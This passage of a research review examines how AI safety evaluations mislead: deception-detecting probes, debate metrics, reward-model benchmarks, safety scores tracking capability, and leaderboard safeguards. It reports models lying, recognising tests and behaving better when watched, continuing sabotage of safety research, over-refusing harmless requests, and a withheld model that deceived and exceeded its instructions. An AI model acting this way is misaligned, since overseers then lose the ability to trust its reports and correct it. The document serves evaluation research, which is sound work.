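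Probes can also detect spontaneous lies in some conditions. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.934 on other spontaneous lies when they read the activations during the answer, but only 0.530 at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. A lack of spontaneous examples in training may explain much of the earlier failure, though the lies and models may differ too much for a direct comparison with the Llama figures. The 0.934 also comes from testing on the same kind of lie as in training, the easiest case for a probe.

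### Whether the model was lying at all

All of these scores assume that the labels are right. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They describe several ways an apparent lie may be something else.

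The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to answer wrongly when it sees the name. To find out, researchers would have to change what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes.

Role-play is harder to rule out. In one MASK item, the model is a secret service agent whose facility has had a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. A model that is playing a character may say false things without trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher, a sign of evaluation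 awareness.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned and was hard to persuade otherwise. By contrast, it dropped the MASK characters almost every time they told it to stop role-playing. If the prompt really convinced Gemini, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

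Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, avoids part of this problem. It is concerned only with whether a model says something it believes to be false, not with whether the model intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that judging this still requires knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues report that probes and a method based on follow-up questions performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

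Some of those settings also have doubtful labels. In Harm Pressure, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous science. If a model gets a question right normally but wrong when the right answer seems likely to help someone do harm, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie. An early version also told the model to reply with a single letter. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which makes it doubtful that the model was trying to deceive the user. The creators have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

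Cooney and colleagues then had another model check the answer key for Llama 3.3's responses in this setting. It disagreed with the key on 13% of the responses labeled "honest" and 34% of those labeled "lying". If that 34% weren't lies, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the responses labeled as lies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it passes, would be at most 83%. But some of the 34% may still be lies, since Llama may have believed the key's wrong answer and then lied about it. Wrong labels could explain some of the poor results on Harm Pressure, though probably not results close to guessing.

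### Lies that researchers train into a model

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build a test with better evidence of belief. They trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief or follow a hidden policy, discuss it openly in their written reasoning, and deny it in their answers. One set of models believes that the user is a woman. These models use the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked.

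To check that the beliefs affected behaviour outside the training examples, they also asked the models new questions where gender mattered indirectly. The models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 78% of the time. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to think of the user as female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time, which makes it doubtful that the model was lying when it denied knowing the user's gender.

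The table compares detection of these trained lies with detection of lies that a system prompt had induced. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
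| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Across 31 models, detectors of prompted lies generally did better on more capable models. Results on trained lies suggest that this trend may not extend to models whose dishonesty comes from training.

Part of the drop is due to thresholds. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers. The instruction-based probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75, but few of those lies crossed the threshold. The type of lie also matters. When the team gave the model the same secret about gender through a system prompt instead of training, the instruction-based probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were already close to guessing. Only the "Did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version (0.85) and worse on the trained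 one, which is the pattern expected if training caused the problem.

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector a large advantage. Smith and colleagues had warned that labels of this kind can't show whether a detector would catch a lie the model never spells out.

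Thresholds can also distort a headline result. In an earlier study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that an instruction-based probe caught 96% of lies in role-play scenarios while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the paper described using each answer's average score. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. The change doesn't affect AUROC, which needs no threshold, but it matters a great deal in use. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers produces about 14 false alarms for every lie it catches.

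### Why judge accuracy misleads in tests of debate

Scalable oversight has a different measurement problem. Researchers have often compared debate between two AI systems with consultancy, in which a weaker judge questions a single system arguing for one answer. They usually measure judge accuracy, which is how often the judge reaches the right answer.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) uses a deliberately useless method called OpenTrust to show why a judge's accuracy can mislead. In OpenTrust, a strong model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a quick test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be right just as often. That accuracy comes entirely from the model's existing honesty, and if the model started to lie, the judge would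 believe every lie.

Researchers have tried to avoid this by assigning the consultant a side at random. Random assignment makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate, because half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. If debate does better, that mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one picked at random.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better a system does by telling the truth. Their agent score difference (ASD) is:

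ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for it. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. A positive ASD means that a system rewarded for convincing the judge does better by being honest.

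Suppose a judge ends up 90% confident in the true answer when a consultant argues for it, and 80% confident in the false answer when a consultant argues for that one. The ASD is log 0.9 − log 0.8 = 0.12, using natural logarithms. If the judge of a debate on the same question gives the true answer 70% and the false one 30%, the ASD is log 0.7 − log 0.3 = 0.85.

Judge accuracy could favour the consultant. If the consultant chooses its own side and picks the truth 95% of the time, the judge's average confidence in the true answer is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 87%, compared with 70% in the debate. Debate gives a much stronger incentive to be honest, but the judge's confidence doesn't reflect this while the consultant is mostly honest anyway. OpenTrust has an ASD of 0 because both probabilities are 1.

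In the team's own experiment, debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, possibly because conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge. The experiment used only 100 school mathematics questions, one weak judge (GPT-4o mini) and a few models from 2024. The researchers also told each system which side to argue for. As with instructed lies, a model that argues for a falsehood on request may be less persuasive than one with its own reasons to deceive.

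An average ASD can hide failures in the same way as a pooled AUROC. If ASD averages 0.85 on 80 questions and −0.50 on the other 20, the overall average is still 0.58, even though lying scores better than telling the truth on a fifth of the questions. Developers are likely to need oversight most on hard questions, where judges are also easiest to mislead.

### Whether a reward model's rank predicts the result of training

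Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which the reward model scores the preferred answer above its alternatives. But a developer using such a benchmark wants to know which reward model will produce the best language model.

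*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a test of whether its benchmark scores predict training results. The team trained the same language model, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. Those with low scores tended to give worse results, but reward models that scored anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when a reward model was built on a different base model from the language model, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. The benchmark score doesn't reflect these mismatches, because it doesn't depend on which language model the developer wants to train.

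Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker connection in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models and compared ranking accuracy with the improvement after training. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be much stronger. The study also measured improvement with another reward model, though the trends were similar when a GPT model was the judge.

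Shang and colleagues explain part of the mismatch by how training works. In the simplest version of their theory, the speed at which training pushes an answer up or down is:

push = (probability of the answer) × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the average reward is 0.5, and the reward model scores two bad answers 0.2 and 0.3, with the worse answer scored higher. Ranking accuracy counts this as an error, but it does little harm because training makes both answers less likely. An error about an answer that the language model almost never gives also has little effect.

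Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a language model gives a mediocre answer with a probability of 30% and an excellent one with a probability of 1%, and their rewards are 0.8 and 1.0. If the average reward is 0, the initial push toward the mediocre answer is 0.24, compared with 0.01 for the excellent one. The language model may then keep giving the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would lead to the excellent one sooner.

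Whether a reward model's error matters therefore depends on which answers the language model already tends to give, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model. Shang and colleagues tried a modified accuracy measure that ignores ranking errors when all the worse answers score below the language model's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. On present evidence, a developer can use these benchmarks to rule out poor reward models, but has to run the training to choose among the good ones.

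## Why an alignment score can rise while alignment does not

On ImageNet, models that did better on the old images mostly did better on new ones too, so a higher score usually meant a better classifier. A higher score on an alignment benchmark is weaker evidence that a model is better aligned. A more capable model may get a better safety score even if nobody has worked to make it safer. A language model, unlike an image classifier, can also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Its developer may also have trained it on scenarios much like the test. Even a correct ranking wouldn't show how often the safest model fails, which a developer needs to know before releasing it.

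### Safety scores that track general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. Their title is their word for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

1. Take the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
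2. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. This is each model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer.

The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
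|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
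| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They compared the safety benchmarks' capability correlations with the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, which was 0.68. A fairer baseline is the correlation between a typical capability benchmark and the combined capability score, about √0.71, or 0.84. The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close to 0.84, so these two benchmarks ranked the models much as another capability test would have.

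The sample included only 26 models, all from early 2024 or before. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, and the real interval is probably wider because several models belong to the same families.

The formula for a score can by itself make the score depend on capability. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score adds a second term to calibration error, the average of c(1 − c) for confidence c, which is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score. In the language-model data, the Brier score had a correlation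 of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities may still measure safety. A model that knows more may repeat fewer myths, which benefits its users. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a property will improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on something else. For the same reason, it is misleading for a developer to credit its safety work for the improvement.

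Ren and colleagues' case against oversight benchmarks is weaker. Researchers use QuALITY, a set of reading questions, as material for oversight experiments, and comparing two methods on the same model controls for capability. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often ignored norms like this same-model comparison once a benchmark became popular.

Later work found that the link to capability depends on the scoring rule. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The benchmark's main metric, the F1 score, correlated at 0.76 with MMLU performance. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16 with it.

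The F1 score also rewards a model that makes no distinctions. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models scored.

On AgentHarm, another of the four, a model's safety score is 1 minus the share of a harmful task that it completes. A model that tries to do harm and fails therefore gets the same score as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest of the 18 models in the main comparison, at 0.89, and was also among the weakest on a test of science knowledge.

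The study also shows how small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to pass fewer harmless records on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

A safety score can also rise because a model refuses more requests of every kind. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks also tended to refuse more harmless ones on a third, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. A single underlying "safety" factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refused requests.

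### When the model recognises the test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it treats as real, and never in those it treats as possible tests. If it treats 10% of the test cases as possible tests, the measured failure rate is 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%. If a newer version does so for 60% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.8%, although the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates two measures of evaluation awareness. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Prompted awareness is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked.

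Some models have become more likely to say, unprompted, that they are being tested. The LessWrong forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a study in which Neo Research put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of recognising the test and adjusting to it, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%.

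These rates depend on the scenario as well as the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no voiced awareness in most of the open models it tested on similar scenarios. The plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the setting. The AISI case study points out that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that nobody yet gives to AI systems.

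A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open models' written answers with a probe's readings of their activations. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts; in each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe distinguished real chats from items in the honesty benchmark MASK with an AUROC above 0.7. But a separate judge model detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers showed such signs.

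This is weaker evidence of silent awareness than it looks. MASK items differ from real chats in subject and style as well as in being tests, so the probe may have detected the subject or style instead, much as some lie detectors react to the wording of a prompt. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the probe did worse than guessing.

*tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites work by the interpretability company Goodfire and UK AISI, which found that newer open models more often voice awareness that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. But a correlation between voiced awareness and good behaviour may not mean that awareness causes the behaviour, since a crude temptation is easy both to recognise as a test and to refuse.

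Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), when Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about testing in models' written reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed. Anthropic did a similar experiment on Sonnet 4.5's activations for the model's system card, or safety report. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how the company suppressed internal features, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of them made the model voice much less awareness and misbehave more.

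One would expect that result if part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. However, suppressing a feature can have side effects. One of the suppressed features concerned rationalism and AI safety, and a model may also need such concepts to behave well in real use.

Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which also steered models towards and away from test awareness, notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake. The effects of steering varied in size and direction from model to model.

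Part of the reason may be that a model's behavior depends on what kind of test it suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a study of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

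The experiments are good evidence that suspecting a test can change what some models do, but they don't give evaluators a way to correct a score for this. Discarding the cases where a model voices suspicion won't fix the score either, because models sometimes suspect a test without saying so, and the remaining cases may not be typical. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a new model because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

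### Training on material that resembles the test

The features that Anthropic suppressed in Sonnet 4.5 had become much more prominent during alignment training. This is probably because such training uses invented scenarios that resemble those in tests. A model could learn from them both to behave well and to recognise when a scenario is invented.

The Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, show a similar but fainter pattern. Heidari and colleagues found at least a weak sign of awareness in 0.9% of the larger model's answers before fine-tuning, 3.4% after the first stage and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Most of these signs were ambiguous. The probe could already separate tests from chats before fine-tuning, so alignment training can't be the only source of the awareness.

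Training on test-like material can be legitimate. A developer who discovers in a test that a model deceives its users ought to train against it, and the training examples will naturally look like the test. The concern is how far the improvement extends. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on only some of the sentence types in HANS, it still failed completely on some of the others. A model trained on stories about an AI facing shutdown might likewise behave perfectly in such stories but be just as likely as before to cut corners on ordinary tasks.

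Test material can also get into training data by accident. Safety researchers publish their scenarios and transcripts so that others can check them, and developers train on text from the web. Fixes for SWE-bench's tasks got into several companies' models this way. A model trained on a published safety test may have learned the expected answer, or just that the situation is a test.

Removing copies of test items from the training data isn't enough to prevent inflated benchmark scores. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Burstein, Adiga and colleagues studied training on artificial data that resembles a benchmark but contains none of its items, so the usual filters miss it. Their Inflation Score measures how much this data widens the gap between accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy on a comparable held-out test. Suppose a model scores 60% on the benchmark and 58% on the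 held-out test without the artificial data, and 75% and 62% with it. The gap grows from 2 points to 13, so 11 of the 15 points gained on the benchmark are inflation and the other 4 carry over to the held-out test.

Their work isn't specifically about safety tests, where the calculation is harder to apply. It requires a second test of the same property that doesn't resemble the training data. Such a test is fairly easy to find for exam questions. For deception, researchers may not know which features of a scenario the model has learned to react to, so a new scenario may resemble the old ones in a way they overlooked.

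### Why rare failures require rates rather than rankings

If models keep their ranking, as they did on ImageNet, researchers can still use it to choose between them, but a decision about safety also requires knowing how often a model fails. If every model fails ten times as often in real use as in the test, the ranking stays the same, but a developer who relied on the test's failure rate will have released a model that is much more dangerous than it seemed.

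The rates that matter are also very low, and the 0.3% that a perfect score on 1,000 items still allows can be far too high. That limit comes from the chance that a model with a failure rate of p passes 1,000 independent trials, which is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing at that confidence level that it fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

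The trials must also be independent. If researchers generate 1,000 prompts as 20 variants each of 50 scenarios, and a model treats all variants of a scenario alike, they have effectively run 50 trials. The limit is then 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

More trials don't help if the test leaves out the situations where the model fails. Suppose 1% of real use consists of a kind of task the test omits, and the model fails on a fifth of those tasks and on no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, but the test will show no failures however long it runs.

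Tests for sabotage show how much the measured rate depends on the situation. UK AISI found no case in which a model sabotaged safety research unprompted. It also tested whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. Both results for Mythos Preview are correct, but neither is its rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often such situations arise.

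Most safety benchmarks aren't designed to estimate how often failures occur in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 of them. It classifies 170 (81%) as testing only for known risks that the designers defined in advance, 33 as searching for new forms of anticipated risks, and two as looking for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The main or only result of 166 benchmarks (79%) is a pass–fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

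Testing for known risks is sensible, and a pass–fail rate can be adequate for a narrow question, but people are wrong to interpret the result as a probability of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple improvement: multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table applies their formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku.

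| Type of request | Refusal rate in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

Yu and colleagues report different results for the last two rows, equivalent to 11,500 and 1,200 per million, which don't follow from their formula. Correcting them reverses the order of the two rows but strengthens the general point. Refusal rates between 81% and 98% correspond to frequencies that differ about 800-fold.

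These are still rough estimates. They assume that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts of the same type. They also don't account for severity, and eleven answers about self-harm could do more damage than 9,010 pieces of sexual content.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers now make costly decisions based on such tests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor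 on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that an alignment test can restrain a company. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI gave up that prospect during intense competition.

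A bad result like this one is also more trustworthy than a good one, because the model failed even though its general capability, its suspicion that it was being tested and its training on similar scenarios would mostly have made it look better than it was. The main reason to doubt the result is that a model may act with less restraint when it suspects a test of its abilities than it would in real use.

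A test that can block a release gives developers a strong reason to get past it, which can weaken the test even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company allows at most five failures in 1,000 trials, and a model's true failure rate is 1%, twice the permitted rate. The model has about a 7% chance of passing. If the company trains ten versions that are all equally bad and tests each on fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. If it also uses the failures to choose training data, later versions will score better on the test whether or not they improve elsewhere.

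Comparing a model with its predecessor is also a weak test because it only ranks the two. A successor could beat GPT-6.1 Astra on both evaluations and still deceive its users too often. Its better score could come from real improvement, better recognition of the test, or narrow training. Ulurmak and Kurban make the same point about proxy measures in general, arguing that a symptom isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it. OpenAI's refusal to release the model shows that the evaluations influenced the company's decision in September 2026, but each later pass will be harder to interpret if the company has used the same evaluations to guide its repairs.

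## Which safeguards have worked

The benchmark safeguards with the strongest mathematical guarantees protect against adaptive overfitting, which did little damage on most of the benchmarks researchers have checked. Easier checks on what a score measures have exposed more serious faults, and most of these checks also apply to interpretability and oversight.

### Hidden labels and submission limits

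Hidden labels stop competitors from copying the answers, and a cap on submissions limits what they can learn from their scores. By the earlier rough calculation, a majority vote over 1,000 lists of random guesses gains about 3 points on 50,000 yes/no labels. The gain grows with the square root of the number of lists, so a cap of 100 submissions would reduce it to about 1 point.

Caps on submissions take almost no effort to impose, but little evidence shows that they helped. ImageNet's validation labels were public and nobody limited their use, yet researchers found little adaptive overfitting there either. Competitors can also evade a cap with extra accounts, as Baidu's team did.

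Kaggle's private test items have a clearer benefit, because a team gains nothing in the final ranking by overfitting to the public ones. The leader of the Higgs competition's public ranking finished eighth in the final one for this reason. Keeping items private does make the public test set smaller. In the photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt studied, 8,400 of the 12,000 test items were private.

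Oversight researchers can copy this arrangement, but they can't hide every scenario, because a developer who has to repair a deceptive model needs to see examples of its deception. One set of scenarios could be used for repairs, and a second set, whose results the developer sees only once, for the decision to release.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to reduce what a competitor learns from each submission. The leaderboard publishes a new error rate only if it is lower than the published best by more than a set margin, η, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. Here is a short run with a margin of 1 point:

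| Submission | Error on the test set | Error needed for a new score | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | any | 20% |
| 2 | 19.4% | below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | below 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.2% | below 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.6% | below 18% | 18% |

The team never learns that its fourth submission did better than its third. With this margin the published error can fall at most about 100 times, however many models the team submits. That leaves far fewer possible histories of feedback than an ordinary leaderboard does, and so far fewer models that the feedback could lead to. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives a guarantee. After k submissions on n items, the probability that the published figure is more than ε + η away from the true error of the best model so far is at most:

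exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4k/η) + 1)

The limit on error depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. With 50,000 items, a well-chosen margin and 95% confidence, the limit is about 9.5 points for 1,000 submissions and 11 points for a million. The same kind of calculation for an ordinary leaderboard gives 33 points for 1,000 submissions and no useful limit for a million. Even an error of 9.5 points is far too large to separate leading models, so the guarantee mainly rules out very large errors.

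The Ladder did much better than its guarantee when Blum and Hardt attacked it with lists of random guesses at 4,000 labels. Its final score was no further off than one would expect from picking the luckiest of the same number of random lists, while the ordinary leaderboard's score was badly wrong. Each new record on the Ladder makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the attacker soon stops getting information.

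They then recomputed the photo-quality leaderboard with the Ladder. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The test couldn't show a benefit, because the competition had hardly any overfitting to prevent.

Extra accounts weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a participant had 30 accounts, as Baidu's team did, the test would need 30 times as much data to stay equally accurate.

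The version that Blum and Hardt tested requires a new model to beat the previous best by at least s/√n instead of a fixed margin, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two and n is the number of test items. This rule would be easy to add to an interpretability leaderboard, but it would show how few improvements can be detected with a small test set. Suppose a new method corrects four errors on a 50-item test and makes two new ones. Its accuracy rises by 4 points, but the required improvement is 4.9 points, so the leaderboard would not publish the new score.

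### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) began the theory behind such methods in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They considered an analyst who repeatedly asks for averages from the same data and chooses each question based on earlier answers. If the analyst gets exact averages, the data needed for reliable answers can grow in proportion to the number of questions. Adding random noise to each answer reduces this growth to roughly the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many questions require about ten times as much data.

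Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this into a practical method called Thresholdout. "Holdout" is another word for a test set. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm, which does the following:

1. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout.
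2. If the two are close, it only confirms this, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added.

With a threshold of 2 points, if a model scores 90% in training and 89.5% on the holdout, the analyst gets only confirmation of the training score. If it scores 95% and 88%, the analyst gets an approximate holdout score, which might be 88.4%. The holdout becomes less reliable mainly through these approximate scores, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask an enormous number of questions.

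The proof relies on differential privacy, a property that computer scientists developed to protect personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any single item in its data barely changes the probability of any output. A model chosen using such outputs can't depend much on particular items, so its average score on the holdout must be close to its average on new data.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data in which nothing predicts the outcome. Choosing the variables that look predictive and then checking them on the same data makes a worthless model look good, and Thresholdout prevented this. Later evidence has weakened their case that such protection was urgent. They cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing holdout data leads to significant overfitting, but a later study of 120 Kaggle competitions found little of it.

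Interpretability researchers face a version of the problem. Someone who searches thousands of SAE features for the best predictors of a concept will find some that fit by chance. An ordinary set of fresh examples usually exposes this, and it is easier to explain than a noisy score.

### Renewing the questions

New test data can reveal adaptive overfitting and contamination. The copies of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are the best evidence that this works, though the bias in the ImageNet copy showed how hard it is to match an old dataset. Contamination can have larger effects than adaptive overfitting. Truong and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Chance can't explain that difference, although the recent problems may have been harder.

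LiveBench updates its tasks every month from recent sources. Wohnig and colleagues credit it with showing that rolling updates slow the leakage of test material, but they rate its resistance to contamination as only partial. They also point out that it depends on one team's willingness to keep writing questions. Even with monthly updates, LiveBench's leading models were nearly tied in the saturation study.

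Changing the questions also makes it harder to compare scores over time. A model that gets 80% in March may be no better than one that gets 78% in June. Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing a fixed fraction of the questions each round and publishing the retired ones for inspection. If a fifth of the questions change, researchers can still compare two models tested one round apart on the other four-fifths.

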